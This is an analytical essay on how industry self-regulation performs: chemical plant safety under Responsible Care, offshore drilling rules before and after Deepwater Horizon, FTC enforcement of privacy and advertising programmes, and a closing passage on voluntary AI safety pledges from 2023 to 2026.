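In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), the same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, reached a more favourable conclusion about accidents. They studied 2,963 plants over the same years and counted 304 accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital. Companies must report such accidents to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency.

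Members' plants actually had more accidents than other plants, at 1.59 a year per 100 plants compared with 1.12. But members also ran larger and more hazardous plants. To correct for selection, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran used the share of a company's toxic emissions that came from hazardous air pollutants. The Clean Air Act requires companies to control these anyway, so a company with a large share gives up less by joining. The table shows their estimates for members' plants, as they presented them in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*

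| Type of accident | Yearly rate per 100 plants without the programme | With the programme | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accidents | 4.31 | 1.32 | 2.99 (69%) |
| Accidents related to the codes or to chemical processes | 6.70 | 0.95 | 5.75 (86%) |
| Fatal accidents | 1.10 | 0.50 | 0.60 (not statistically significant) |

The evidence for a 69% reduction is weak. The first two results are significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than researchers normally use. The estimates also imply that members' plants would have had almost four times as many accidents as non-members' plants if the members had not joined. And the second row covers only some of the accidents in the first, so its true rate can't be higher. Responsible Care may have prevented accidents, but we can't tell how many from these estimates.

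Responsible Care could plausibly have reduced accidents but not pollution. An explosion destroys equipment, injures employees and raises the company's insurance and legal costs, so a company gains from preventing one. Much of prevention is managers paying attention, which Responsible Care encouraged by requiring safety audits and a chief executive's signature. Workers also have an interest in helping. Cutting pollution often means buying expensive equipment or redesigning a process, and the law left several of the chemicals in the inventory unregulated, so a company that released less of them might save nothing.

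The gain from cheating (G in the deterrence condition) was small for accidents and large for pollution, and the association's own sanction was negligible for both. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran conclude that a private programme works best as a complement to regulation. For accidents, OSHA's inspections and fines and the threat of lawsuits already gave managers reasons to follow the programme's guidance.

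Responsible Care also changed how companies dealt with people outside their plants. Nash describes a study of sixteen medium-sized members by Howard and colleagues. Some members said the programme had made little difference, while others said it had changed how they thought about safety. Nearly all had become more involved with local residents, and all sixteen had begun to check how transport firms handled their chemicals, improvements that the emissions data don't measure.

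### Outside inspectors

The association slowly tightened the programme. From 1994 a member could invite a team of industry managers and outsiders, led by a consultant, to check whether it had the management systems the codes required. About half of the members had done so by July 2000. The team checked, for instance, whether a company had a plan for a chemical spill on the road, but not whether the plan would work. The company owned the report and decided who could read it. In June 2000 the board decided to rank members on parts of their performance and circulate the rankings among them.

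Independent certification became compulsory for all members in 2005. King later said his study with Lenox had helped bring about outside verification and a system for disciplining members. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he wrote that the changes seemed to have had a positive effect. His evidence was that members had become more likely to adopt management systems that were reducing toxic waste. But he was describing the results of his own advice, and adopting a management system is an indirect sign of lower pollution.

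Li, Khanna and Vidovic tested certification more directly in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*. Using data on 1,136 plants from 1996 to 2010, they compared the change in accidents at members' plants after 2005 with the change at other plants, and found no statistically significant effect. Serious accidents are rare, so a study of this size could miss a moderate improvement, but the result does not support the idea that certification solved the programme's problems.

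A certifier raises the chance of detecting a violation (p), which does little if nothing happens to the violator. The association of chemical distributors, the firms that store and deliver chemicals for manufacturers, went further, expelling three companies in 1995 for refusing an outside check of their policies and later nine more for refusing an on-site inspection. Nash thinks the association was able to be tougher because its members' customers and suppliers cared about the result. Responsible Care required manufacturers to check their distributors, and a manufacturer could take its business elsewhere. Nobody had yet shown that the stricter code made distributors safer, but it had a sanction that antitrust law allowed, since each manufacturer could decide for itself whom to deal with.

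### Promises under surveillance

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, looked at American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some of these plants had promised the EPA, rather than each other as Responsible Care's members did, that they would find and correct their own violations. Short and Toffel studied which plants kept that promise.

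Plants were more likely to keep their promise when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were also more likely to keep it when they had made it without an explicit threat of sanctions. Plants with a poor record of obeying the law were less likely to keep theirs.

Surveillance helped while threats didn't, even though both are forms of government pressure. A made-up example shows how this can happen. An agency threatens a company with a $5 million penalty unless it agrees to police itself. The company signs because signing costs almost nothing, but carrying out the agreement would cost $1 million. If there is a 5% chance that an inspector will later discover that the company did nothing, breaking the agreement costs it $250,000 on average, so it does nothing. If the chance is 30%, the expected cost is $1.5 million, so the company does the work.

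Short and Toffel put more weight on motives. A company may volunteer because its managers think they ought to obey the law, and surveillance reminds them that the law matters and that their rivals must obey it too. Under threat, a company may make the same promise to get rid of the regulator. Their data can't fully rule out a simpler explanation, that the companies most willing to comply volunteered before anyone threatened them.

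On either explanation, an agency that threatens but rarely inspects will probably collect many promises and learn little about whether companies keep them. The threat of government enforcement, which William O. Douglas compared to a shotgun behind the door, is a poor substitute for inspection. The agency also cannot safely rely on self-policing to inspect less at the companies with the worst records, because those companies are the least likely to do what they promised.

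## Offshore drilling: a regulator that adopted the industry's standards

Unlike Responsible Care, oil drilling in the Gulf of Mexico had a government regulator. The Interior Department leased companies the seabed, issued their permits, inspected their rigs and could order them to stop work. But it took many of its safety rules from the American Petroleum Institute (API), the trade association that lobbied for the same companies. When the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in April 2010, federal rules barely covered some of the decisions that led to the disaster, so the department's power to punish gave companies little reason to take more care over those decisions.

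### Standards written by a lobbyist

API published its first standard, on the threads of drill pipe, in 1924. *Organizational Responses of Transnational Private Regulators after Major Accidents* (Delimatsis, Bijlmakers and Borowicz, 2023) reports that API has since written nearly 700 standards, and that national regulators use them more than any other organization's. The Interior Department had practical reasons to adopt them. Oil companies employ most of the people who understand deep wells, and the government can't match the salaries those companies pay. Relying on the industry's standards does little harm for pipe threads, because every company wants its pipes to fit together.

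Safety standards can be expensive to meet, though, and API works by consensus among members that range from global oil companies to small independents. The national commission that investigated the disaster described the result in *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of its 2011 report. An industry representative told the commission that API's safety standards increasingly represented the "lowest common denominator", a level almost every operator could easily reach. Once the department adopted such a standard, it became the federal rule.

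The Minerals Management Service (MMS), the Interior agency that supervised offshore drilling, did try to go further. In 1991 it began work on a rule that would make every operator run a safety management system, a set of procedures for identifying hazards, deciding how to control them and checking that the controls work. API asked MMS to wait while it wrote its own standard. MMS agreed and helped draft it. API published the standard, Recommended Practice 75, in 1993 as guidance that no company had to follow. The first edition didn't cover drilling rigs, according to a passage from the commission's report quoted in Oil Change International's *API is compromised says deepwater report*.

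MMS tried again in 2006 and 2009. The 2009 proposal covered only four of the standard's thirteen elements, according to BSEE (2024), the agency that now regulates offshore safety. It would have required companies to analyse hazards, control changes to equipment and procedures, write operating procedures and keep critical equipment in working order. MMS chose these four because its accident reports often showed poor awareness of risk and poor discipline. API still objected, arguing that the industry had an admirable safety record, that voluntary programmes could better suit each company's culture, and that a detailed plan on paper wouldn't ensure better performance. MMS hadn't finished the rule when the rig exploded.

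As in the model by Maxwell and colleagues, a voluntary measure, Recommended Practice 75, helped delay a mandatory rule, in this case for 17 years. Unlike the measures in their model, it didn't bind the companies.

MMS had its own reasons to give way, in part because it collected the government's revenue from offshore leases as well as enforcing safety. Graham and Reilly (2011), who had chaired the commission, told Congress in *Testimony of Senator Bob Graham and the Honorable William Reilly* that demands for revenue and faster permits had often pushed safety aside. They also found that MMS lacked money and technical expertise. MMS had more formal power over standards than FERC has over electricity, because it could write the rules itself. Yet it let the offshore industry delay a standard for nearly two decades, while FERC has ordered the electricity industry to produce standards it didn't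 want.

### What the rules left out

BP was finishing an exploratory well called Macondo, about 50 miles off Louisiana, using a rig owned by Transocean and cement from Halliburton. The cement at the bottom of the well was supposed to keep oil and gas out. It had repeatedly failed Halliburton's own laboratory tests, but the company's managers let the job continue, apparently without first confirming a good test result.

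The crew then ran a negative-pressure test, which lowers the pressure inside the well to see whether oil or gas leaks in from the surrounding rock. The test showed that the cement had failed, but the crew judged it a success and went on removing the heavy drilling mud that could have helped hold back the oil and gas. The explosion killed 11 people, and more than four million barrels of oil escaped over nearly three months.

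The commission found no meaningful federal rules on cementing a well or testing the cement. No rule set out how to conduct a negative-pressure test or what counted as passing, so an inspector on the rig that evening would have had no federal criteria for judging the crew's test. Both the chance of detection (p) and the public penalty (F) in the deterrence condition depend on having a rule to break, so more inspectors or larger fines would have done little about a badly run test.

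The companies still faced enormous costs if the well blew out, and BP put $20 billion in escrow for private claims. But the law limited a company's liability for damages from an offshore spill to $75 million, apart from the cost of removing the oil. The limit didn't apply if the company had been grossly negligent or had broken a federal safety rule, among other exceptions. Where the department had no rule, victims had one fewer way to get past the limit. Graham and Reilly added that a company with less money than BP might have gone bankrupt long before paying for all the damage.

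A rule on cement tests might not have saved the rig by itself. The commission blamed poor management at all three companies, whose staff missed several warnings and failed to share what they knew. It also concluded that the whole industry needed to change, partly because contractors such as Halliburton and Transocean worked for many other oil companies. API rejected this, and Safety+Health's *Blame to go around* quoted one of its directors as saying the finding did "a great disservice" to thousands of conscientious workers. API was right that one accident can't show how every company treats safety. But the gaps in the federal rules applied to every company in the Gulf, and operators there reported 79 losses of well control between 1996 and 2009.

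### Deaths in American and European waters

The commission also found that from 2004 to 2009, offshore oil and gas workers in American waters died at more than four times the European rate per hour worked, although many of the same companies operated in both places. It took this as a sign that the danger depended on safety cultures and regulatory systems as well as the nature of the work. Weaver, in a law review article on offshore regulators, reads the commission as saying that regulation was the most likely explanation, but the commission also named culture.

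Regulation differed between the North Sea and the Gulf. In 1988, explosions on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. Britain then began to require a "safety case", in which a company shows how it has identified an installation's hazards and will control them. Many companies that operated in the Gulf already worked this way in the North Sea.

The figures don't show how much of the gap is due to regulation. The commission's chart combined data from an association of drilling contractors, an association of producers and a forum of regulators. The regulators' data covered only 2007 to 2009 and, for Europe, included only Britain, Norway and the Netherlands. Comparing the same companies in two places removes some differences, but the Gulf and the North Sea may still differ in their installations, weather and workforce.

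Graham and Reilly noted that the United States had the highest reported death rate among its peers but the lowest reported injury rate, which suggests that American companies failed to report many injuries. Deaths are harder to leave out, so missing reports probably don't explain the gap in death rates, but they do make it risky to judge American safety by injury figures.

Death rates are also a poor measure of blowout risk, because a worker can die in a fall while the well is under control. BP reported in 2009 that its injury rates and spills had fallen by about 75% since 1999, and its recent drilling record in the Gulf was reportedly excellent. In the same decade, an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people. Investigators found that BP had measured and rewarded preventing everyday injuries but neglected the risk of a catastrophe.

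### An INPO for oil

The commission urged the oil industry to create a safety institute modelled on INPO, the body through which nuclear utilities inspect one another. The institute's staff and experts on loan from oil companies would inspect drilling operations, starting with the riskiest. The institute would promote the strictest standards in use in the world, and companies might have to report their scores to their boards and insurers.

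The commission saw good reasons to expect this to work. Oil companies had plenty of money, and one company's blowout had damaged them all. Because the public owns the oil under the outer continental shelf, the Interior Department could also refuse to lease the seabed to any company that didn't join the institute. That would have given the institute even more leverage than INPO gets from the utilities' insurer.

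But drilling was harder to police than nuclear power. Nuclear plants were fixed sites with a few known designs, while rigs moved between different geological conditions and the technology kept changing. Oil companies also competed, and Michael Bromwich, who led the agency that temporarily replaced MMS, warned that they might not want rivals' inspectors to see confidential technology. Executives also feared antitrust claims. The industry was more fragmented than the nuclear utilities, though the commission pointed out that the utilities had also been fragmented before Three Mile Island.

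The commission insisted that the institute be independent of API, because API was a lobbyist with a record of opposing safety rules and couldn't credibly police its own members. It also wanted self-policing to supplement government oversight and never replace it, and gave two examples of what could go wrong. In 2004 the SEC began a voluntary programme that let large investment banks assess their own risks. Its chairman called the programme "fundamentally flawed" and ended it in 2008, after banks such as Bear Stearns had badly misjudged the housing market. The Environmental Protection Agency had stepped back from regulating toxic coal ash and relied on the electric utilities' own plan. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee failed and released more than a billion gallons of the ash.

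### What the government and the industry built

The Interior Secretary abolished MMS on 18 June 2010, according to the Department of the Interior's *OCS Safety Oversight Board Report*. The department later assigned leasing and safety to separate agencies, as the National Academies' *Modernizing the U.S. Offshore Oil and Gas Inspection Program* (2021) describes. The safety agency, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), remained within the Interior Department. The commission had wanted Congress to create an independent safety authority, whose head would serve a fixed term spanning presidential administrations.

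In October 2010 the department made safety management systems compulsory. It based the rule on API's Recommended Practice 75 and required all thirteen elements, not just the four MMS had proposed. In 2013 BSEE added four more, including workers' authority to stop unsafe work. Operators could previously audit themselves, and the first audits varied so much in method and scope that BSEE couldn't tell how well many of the systems worked. The 2013 rule therefore required outside auditors. An operator must have an audit within two years of setting up its system and every three years after that, and must send BSEE a plan to correct any deficiencies.

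API created the industry's institute, the Center for Offshore Safety, in March 2011 as one of its own units, although the commission had recommended the opposite. Delimatsis and colleagues found that API approves the Center's board members, charter and annual plans, and reviews the work the Center produces for members and the public.

BSEE nevertheless gave the Center a formal role. In 2015 it approved the Center to accredit auditors, and by 2021 it hadn't approved any other body. It had already written three of the Center's auditing standards into the 2013 rule. An oil company must therefore follow a system based on an API standard and hire an auditor that is accredited by API's Center and follows the Center's standards. BSEE receives the audit results and can visit facilities, order extra audits or conduct them itself, but the rule gives it no penalties to use against the Center. According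 to Delimatsis and colleagues, the rule also doesn't say how independent an auditor must be from the company that hires it. They conclude that API had more influence after the disaster than before it.

The case for the arrangement is that BSEE lacked the staff and expertise to audit every operator, and the Center had already begun training and accrediting auditors. Audits became more consistent once the Center took charge. But if BSEE rarely audits companies itself, its staff have less chance to learn to recognize a bad audit.

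The Center also had few members. API members that work offshore have to join, but other companies don't. In March 2021 its members were 11 of about 60 operators, three of 17 drilling contractors and four service companies. Non-members still had to undergo the federal audits, but they didn't have to share accident data through the Center. A 2016 National Academies report suggested making membership mandatory in the Gulf, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Center's director responds to NAS report on improving offshore safety*. The Center later changed its prices and attracted several more companies, including Apache, according to Hart Energy's sponsored article *Safety First, Safety Always*.

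The department also kept adopting API's documents. When the first Trump administration loosened the drilling rules in May 2019, the final version included an API bulletin that hadn't been in the draft released for public comment. The Project on Government Oversight (POGO) said the bulletin would let companies keep drilling when they would otherwise have had to stop.

### What the audits found

In its 2024 review, BSEE analysed 50 audits carried out between late 2020 and late 2023. Every operator had a programme for all 17 required elements, and 12 of the elements had improved since earlier audits. Most of the serious problems were in the other five, as in previous rounds, which BSEE described as "stalled progress". Those five included all four elements that MMS had singled out in 2009. They may be the hardest to get right because they govern physical work on the rig more than paperwork, but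 they are also the most likely to prevent a blowout.

Companies often fixed the immediate problem an audit found, for example by correcting a document or restocking protective equipment, but not its cause. Auditors also seldom looked at some of the riskiest work. BSEE found that the typical drilling rig in operation hadn't been part of an audit for several years, if ever, although auditors had reached almost all the deepwater production platforms. The safety and environmental measures that companies report each year had levelled off and, in some cases, worsened.

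API's *Improvements to Offshore Safety* lists 96 new offshore standards since the disaster, but the audits show that companies can adopt a standard without applying it properly. API was partly right when it argued in 2009 that a plan on paper wouldn't guarantee better performance, but that is a good reason to enforce the plan rather than leave it voluntary.

BSEE has enforced paperwork requirements more firmly than the safety work the documents describe. In 2013 it cited 12 operators over their audits and ordered five of them to halt operations because they hadn't submitted the required documents. A policy it adopted in 2019 limits citations mostly to cases where a company fails to submit a document, so a company that files a weak correction plan on time faces little risk of a citation. Outsiders can't easily check how often BSEE acts on anything other than missing documents, because its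 public list of violations doesn't give the reasons for them. It also published little about the audits between 2015 and 2019.

In 2024, BSEE said it would warn executives that they could face enforcement if they kept failing to fix the underlying problems. It also supported updating the federal rule to match the fourth edition of Recommended Practice 75, which API published in 2019. The new edition puts more emphasis on managing risk and less on documents. But Delimatsis and colleagues say it still lacks some basic principles for preventing major accidents, such as a goal for reducing risk.

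By late 2025 the Center was offering training in the fourth edition, according to Offshore Engineer (2025), but that isn't evidence of how strictly the government was enforcing the rule. BSEE's review covers audits only up to late 2023, so it can't show whether federal oversight became stronger or weaker in 2025 and 2026. The next round of audits should finish around late 2026 under the three-year schedule. If BSEE publishes the results, they will show whether auditors have started to reach the drilling rigs.

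## Privacy and advertising: private programmes that refer cases to the FTC

An offshore operator that ignored API's voluntary safety management standard in the 1990s broke no law, but the FTC can use deception law against a company that falsely tells the public it follows a voluntary standard. Privacy programmes and the advertising industry's own complaints body both rely on this power, with very different results. Hundreds of companies falsely claimed to belong to one privacy programme, while nearly all advertisers accept the complaints body's decisions.

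### What the FTC must prove

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive" business practices. According to the FTC's guide to its powers (FTC, 2025), a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably about something material, meaning something that matters to the consumer's decision. A shop clearly meets this test if it promises never to sell its customers' email addresses and then sells them. Deception is much harder to prove if the shop says only that it "values your privacy", because almost nothing it does would show that statement to be false.

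A company that promised nothing can still break Section 5 if its conduct is unfair. But the FTC then has to show that the conduct is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs. It is usually easier to show that a company broke a promise.

A company can settle by accepting an order without admitting liability. If it fights, the case goes to an administrative law judge, then to the FTC's commissioners and possibly to a federal appeals court. Either way, a first violation usually leads to an order to stop rather than a fine. A federal court can then impose civil penalties only if the company breaks the order. Fines for a first offence are possible mainly where a company has knowingly broken a specific FTC rule or certain other laws. The FTC can also sue to recover consumers' losses, but only after the administrative case and any appeals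 are over, and it must show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent.

In 2011 Google settled FTC charges that it had broken its privacy promises to Gmail users through its Buzz social network. It accepted an order but paid no fine. A year later it paid $22.5 million to settle charges that it had violated the order by misleading users of Apple's Safari browser about tracking.

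Penalizing only the second violation weakens deterrence. Suppose the FTC has a 10% chance of catching a company's first broken promise and, because it then watches the company more closely, a 50% chance of catching a second. If only the second carries a $20 million penalty, a company that breaks its promise twice would pay an average of $1 million (0.1 × 0.5 × $20 million). If the first carried the same penalty, that violation alone would cost the company an average of $2 million. A company that stops cheating once it receives an order pays no penalty.

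### Safe Harbor

European law restricts transfers of personal data to countries with weaker privacy protection. In 2000 the European Commission accepted an American arrangement called Safe Harbor, which let companies receive the data if they promised to follow seven privacy principles. A company certified its compliance to the US Commerce Department every year and published a privacy policy that mentioned Safe Harbor. The department then added the company to a public list, but nobody had to check whether its certification was true.

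Few companies joined Safe Harbor in its first year, and those that did complied poorly. The World Privacy Forum's *Commerce and International Privacy Activities* reports that a 2001 study found no evidence of significant oversight by the Commerce Department. European reviews in 2002 and 2004 raised similar concerns, and the second found that fewer than half of the organisations it examined had posted policies covering all seven principles. The department nevertheless claimed in 2007 that Europeans saw it as a "gold standard". The FTC didn't bring its first Safe Harbor case until 2009.

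In *The US Safe Harbor*, a study for the Australian consultancy Galexia, Connolly (2008) had by then checked every entry on the department's list. Of the 1,597 entries, only 1,109 were current members. Connolly tested these against just one of the seven principles, which required members to give people a way to resolve disputes, and only 348 passed. Some companies had no privacy policy on their websites, and others had one that didn't mention Safe Harbor. Another 209 entries named a dispute service that Connolly considered unaffordable. The cheapest arbitrator at one of these services cost $120 an hour with a four-hour minimum, plus a $950 fee, so a complaint could cost at least $1,430.

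The figure of 348 depends partly on what Connolly chose to count as a failure. For example, he excluded companies that made people ask for the policy or use a password to see it. His count of false claims is harder to dispute. He found 206 organisations whose websites falsely claimed current membership of Safe Harbor, about one for every five real members. More than half of these claims were over a year old.

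Connolly also identified a gap in the law. A company that ignored the requirement to publish a privacy policy might have made no public promise for the FTC to enforce, so it could be safer from the FTC than a company that published a policy and broke it.

In October 2009 the FTC announced settlements with six companies. Hunton Privacy Blog's *FTC Takes Additional Safe Harbor Related Enforcement Actions* (2009) called this a considerable increase in enforcement. Six is less than 3% of the number of false claims Connolly had found a year earlier. According to Foley & Lardner's *FTC Obtains Consent Orders Against Companies Claiming to Be Safe Harbor Certified*, all six had once been Safe Harbor members but had let their certification lapse without changing their privacy policies. The settlements barred them from misrepresenting their membership of any privacy programme but imposed no fine.

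These were easy cases, because the FTC only had to compare a company's website with the Commerce Department's list. To find out whether a member followed the principles, the FTC had to investigate how it used people's data. The FTC first charged a company with violating the principles in the Buzz case against Google, and it later brought Safe Harbor charges against Facebook and MySpace. Galexia (2013) acknowledged some improvement in compliance and enforcement but told the European Parliament that the number of false claims remained high.

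By then, Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance had put the arrangement in doubt, and the European Commission was demanding changes. The FTC brought 12 cases in January 2014 and another 13 in August 2015. About three quarters of its 39 Safe Harbor cases date from those last two years. The timing suggests that the risk of losing the arrangement did more to prompt enforcement than the false claims, which had been public knowledge since 2008. The EU's highest court struck down Safe Harbor in October 2015, mainly because of the surveillance.

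The Commerce Department took on more work under Privacy Shield, which replaced Safe Harbor in 2016. It agreed to check a company's certification before listing it, publish the names of companies it removed, search for false claims and refer them to the FTC. Members had to offer Europeans free dispute resolution, which addressed the $1,430 cost noted earlier. The FTC brought its first three Privacy Shield cases in September 2017, a little over a year after the programme opened, compared with about nine years for Safe Harbor. The EU court struck down Privacy Shield too, in 2020. The Data Privacy Framework, which replaced it in 2023, kept these checks but also kept self-certification and the reliance on Section 5, so a company that made a false claim for the first time still usually faced an order rather than a fine.

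### Who checks the certifiers?

Some Safe Harbor members paid a private company to certify their privacy practices, but this didn't prevent false claims of membership. Of the 206 organisations that Connolly caught making such claims, 36 were certified as members under a private seal scheme. TRUSTe, the best-known seal company, had certified 26 organisations that weren't on the current membership list.

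TRUSTe told the public that it rechecked every certified site annually. In November 2014, the FTC alleged that TRUSTe had skipped these checks more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. The FTC also alleged that after TRUSTe became a for-profit company in 2008, it kept recertifying sites whose policies described it as a non-profit. TRUSTe had originally supplied that wording. TRUSTe settled for $200,000 and promised not to misrepresent its checks or its corporate status.

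TRUSTe replied that the missed checks were less than 10% of the total, according to Winston & Strawn's *Seal Program TRUSTe Settles FTC Charges*. The $200,000 it paid comes to less than $200 for each of the more than 1,000 missed checks. If each check would have cost more than that in staff time, TRUSTe saved money by skipping them, leaving aside the damage to its reputation. The case depended on TRUSTe's use of the word "annually". The FTC would have found it harder to prove deception by a certifier that promised only "regular" checks.

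The FTC has more control over the programmes that certify children's websites, because it has to approve them. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires websites to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13. The FTC treats a website as complying with the law if it joins an approved private programme. These programmes must have rules at least as strict as the FTC's and must assess their members independently. When the FTC approved a programme run by the company Aristotle in 2012, it explained that members mostly face the programme's discipline instead of a formal FTC investigation. A careless programme can do more harm than a careless seal company, because it protects its members from the regulator.

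Early in 2021 the FTC warned Aristotle that it might not be monitoring its members properly. Aristotle's reply didn't satisfy the agency, and staff said they would recommend withdrawing the company's approval. Aristotle left the programme on 1 June, and in August the FTC announced that it had removed the company from its list. Aristotle's members lost their favourable treatment. Samuel Levine, who led the FTC's consumer protection bureau, saw "a clear conflict of interest" in programmes that take money from the companies they police.

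Aristotle was one of seven approved programmes and the first the FTC had removed in about two decades. The FTC had known since at least 2014 that a certifier could skip checks for years, so the lack of earlier removals may not mean that the other programmes did their work well. TRUSTe also ran an approved children's programme, and its FTC order required it to report more about that programme and keep records for ten years.

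The FTC extended closer reporting to every programme when it amended the COPPA rule in 2025. Programmes now have to publish their member lists and tell the FTC more about their work. A public list lets outsiders look for false claims, as Connolly did with Safe Harbor. But companies still pay the programmes that certify them, so the FTC must keep checking whether the payments affect the programmes' judgement.

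### Advertising's complaints body

The advertising industry founded the National Advertising Division (NAD) in 1971 in response to calls for government regulation. NAD is part of BBB National Programs, a private non-profit organisation, and judges whether national advertisements are truthful. It asks the advertiser for evidence and either accepts the claim or recommends that the company change or drop it. The losing side can appeal to a panel of five people from advertising and universities. NAD can't fine anyone or order an advertisement off the air.

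NAD closed 143 cases in 2025, according to BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Annual Report 2025* (2026). Competitors brought 106 of them, public interest groups brought three, and NAD opened the other 34 after monitoring advertisements itself. NAD found the advertiser's claims fully supported in only six cases. In another, it recommended that a company change its claim that its AI product made people more productive, because the company's study had only measured whether users felt more productive.

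Natural Products Insider's *How National Advertising Division Has Increased Trust in Dietary Supplement Advertising* reports a high compliance rate of about 95% for NAD and two related bodies, and Olshan's *NAD Expands Its Referral Processes to Include Attorneys General* cites a reported 97% for NAD. These figures seem to cover companies that received a decision, so they may exclude those that refused to take part. In 2025 NAD referred 12 cases to government agencies, about 8% of the cases it closed. Four of the 12 came from the 24 cases in which it checked whether a company had followed an earlier decision.

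NAD refers companies that don't answer a complaint properly or won't follow the decision, usually to the FTC. Frankfurt Kurnit's *NAD to FTC* notes that FTC staff often say such cases "go to the top of the pile". NAD also reports the advertisement to social media platforms, which can remove it under their own rules.

Two people have published counts of what the FTC did with these referrals. Kelley Drye's *FTC Associate Director for Advertising Practices Elucidates the Commission’s Handling of Referrals* reports the count by Mary Engle, then an FTC official, which covers 50 referrals between January 2011 and August 2016. Alexander Goldman, a lawyer at NAD, covered 38 closed cases from 2015 to 2018 in an article republished by BBB National Programs. Their categories differ slightly, and Engle's percentages add up to 98%.

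| Outcome | Engle, 50 referrals | Goldman, 38 closed cases |
|---|---|---|
| Company returned to NAD | 22% | 13 (34%) |
| Settled without a formal investigation (Engle), or company changed or dropped the advertisement (Goldman) | 20% | 14 (37%) |
| FTC investigated and closed the case | 8% | 3 (8%) |
| FTC took no action, or outcome unclear | 22% | 8 (21%) |
| Still under review | 14% | Left out |
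| Connected to an existing FTC case | 8% | Not listed |
| Connected to somebody else's lawsuit | 2% | Not listed |
| FTC law enforcement action | 2% | None listed |

Goldman concludes that ignoring NAD is unwise, because the FTC usually follows up. He has an interest in saying so, but by Engle's figures, too, the FTC did something about most referrals. Its response was usually mild, and only one of the 50 referrals in her figures led to law enforcement action.

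### Is a rare referral enough?

BBB National Programs takes a low number of referrals as a good sign. If companies expect the FTC to take referrals seriously, they will comply with NAD, which will seldom need to refer them. The average fell from 12 referrals a year in 2013–2020 to five a year in 2021–2024, according to BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Annual Report 2024* (2025). The number rose to nine in 2024 and 12 in 2025, though such small numbers vary a lot from year to year.

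The rarity of FTC cases is weak evidence by itself. They were also rare in Safe Harbor's early years, when false claims were common and almost nobody looked for them. The outcomes of referrals are more informative. The Coldest Water, a maker of drinks bottles, ignored NAD's questions about social media videos showing its products. About a month after the referral, the FTC reported that it had told the company about the referral and that the company had agreed to cooperate, according to Mondaq's *What Happens When NAD Refers a Matter to the FTC*. The company changed its behaviour without an investigation or a fine. About a third of Goldman's cases ended with the company returning to NAD, so the FTC's involvement probably matters.

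Such a mild threat works because the stakes are low. Suppose dropping a slogan would cost a company $50,000 in sales. If the company refuses, NAD refers the case to the FTC, which follows up three times out of four. Answering the FTC costs $100,000 in legal fees, and the company then has to drop the slogan anyway. Refusing therefore costs an average of $75,000 in fees, more than the $50,000 in sales at stake. But if the slogan earns $5 million a year and the FTC takes a year to act, the company does much better by refusing.

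Delays can be much longer than a year. NAD referred Coorga Nutraceuticals, which sold a supplement that supposedly got rid of grey hair, in December 2013. The FTC sued in May 2015, and the case ended in September 2016 with an agreed payment of $391,335. Conair, by contrast, gave up its claim that Cuisinart was "The Most Trusted Name in the Kitchen" about two months after its referral in 2018.

NAD also benefits from dealing with the same advertisers repeatedly. About two thirds of the companies it referred in 2017 and 2018 had never taken part in a case before. Experienced advertisers may comply because they know the FTC will follow up, or because they bring complaints themselves and want their rivals to obey NAD.

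NAD's compliance rate also excludes advertisements that nobody challenges. Competitors start most of its cases, and they have little reason to complain about an exaggeration that the whole industry uses. Nasdaq's dealers kept quiet about their shared pricing habits for the same reason. NAD's own monitoring covers part of this gap, but it produced only 34 closed cases in 2025.

### Advertising and physical safety

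Advertising suits this system because competitors can see each other's advertisements, buy the products and test them. Competitors rarely see inside each other's plants or laboratories, so a private safety body can't rely on them to find most violations. It needs its own inspectors with a right of access, as INPO has.

Safety measures also tend to cost more than dropping a slogan. A company can save millions by postponing a repair, so a letter from a regulator may not be enough to make it carry out the repair. Section 5 is poorly suited to this problem because the first violation usually leads to an order, and penalties come only after a second. If a company breaks a safety promise and its plant explodes, the threat of a penalty for the next violation does little good. False advertisements for medicines can also injure people, but stopping an advertisement partway through its run at least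 protects later customers.

Congress can strengthen referrals by attaching fines to a first violation, as it did for children's privacy with COPPA. NAD's sister body for children's advertising referred the video app Musical.ly, later part of TikTok, to the FTC. The company paid $5.7 million under COPPA, according to Manatt's *Numbers Don't Lie*. Because the law set the privacy rules, the FTC didn't have to rely on Musical.ly's own promises.

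Some of NAD's methods could still work for safety. Its procedure is to refer companies that refuse to cooperate, whereas INPO has more discretion over what it tells the NRC. NAD's referrals are public, and the FTC has posted more than 100 letters since 2006 explaining how it resolved them, so companies can judge whether the threat is real. A safety body could publish the same information while keeping technical details confidential.

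The process would have to be faster, though. Two months was quick enough for a slogan about kitchen appliances, but it could have been too slow for the corroded reactor lid at Davis-Besse.

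## AI safety pledges and the 2026 White House accord

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have been making public safety promises since 2023. Leaders of six technology companies signed the latest set at the White House on 29 September 2026. No federal agency supervises these promises as the SEC supervises FINRA, although some states have begun to write similar duties into law. If a company breaks a promise, federal officials must rely on laws Congress wrote for other purposes, such as the law against deceptive practices that backs NAD.

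### Promises from 2023 to 2026

In July 2023, President Biden's White House announced voluntary commitments by seven companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Among other things, they promised "red-teaming", in which testers deliberately try to make a model do something dangerous. *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the White House's text of the commitments, limited the promises about particular models to ones more powerful than any already released, so they didn't cover the models the companies were then selling. O'Brien and Miller reported that some commitments called for outside oversight but didn't specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

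More companies made similar commitments in September 2023. According to the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments September 2023* (2023), the companies intended to keep these commitments until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. Congress hadn't passed such a law by December 2026.

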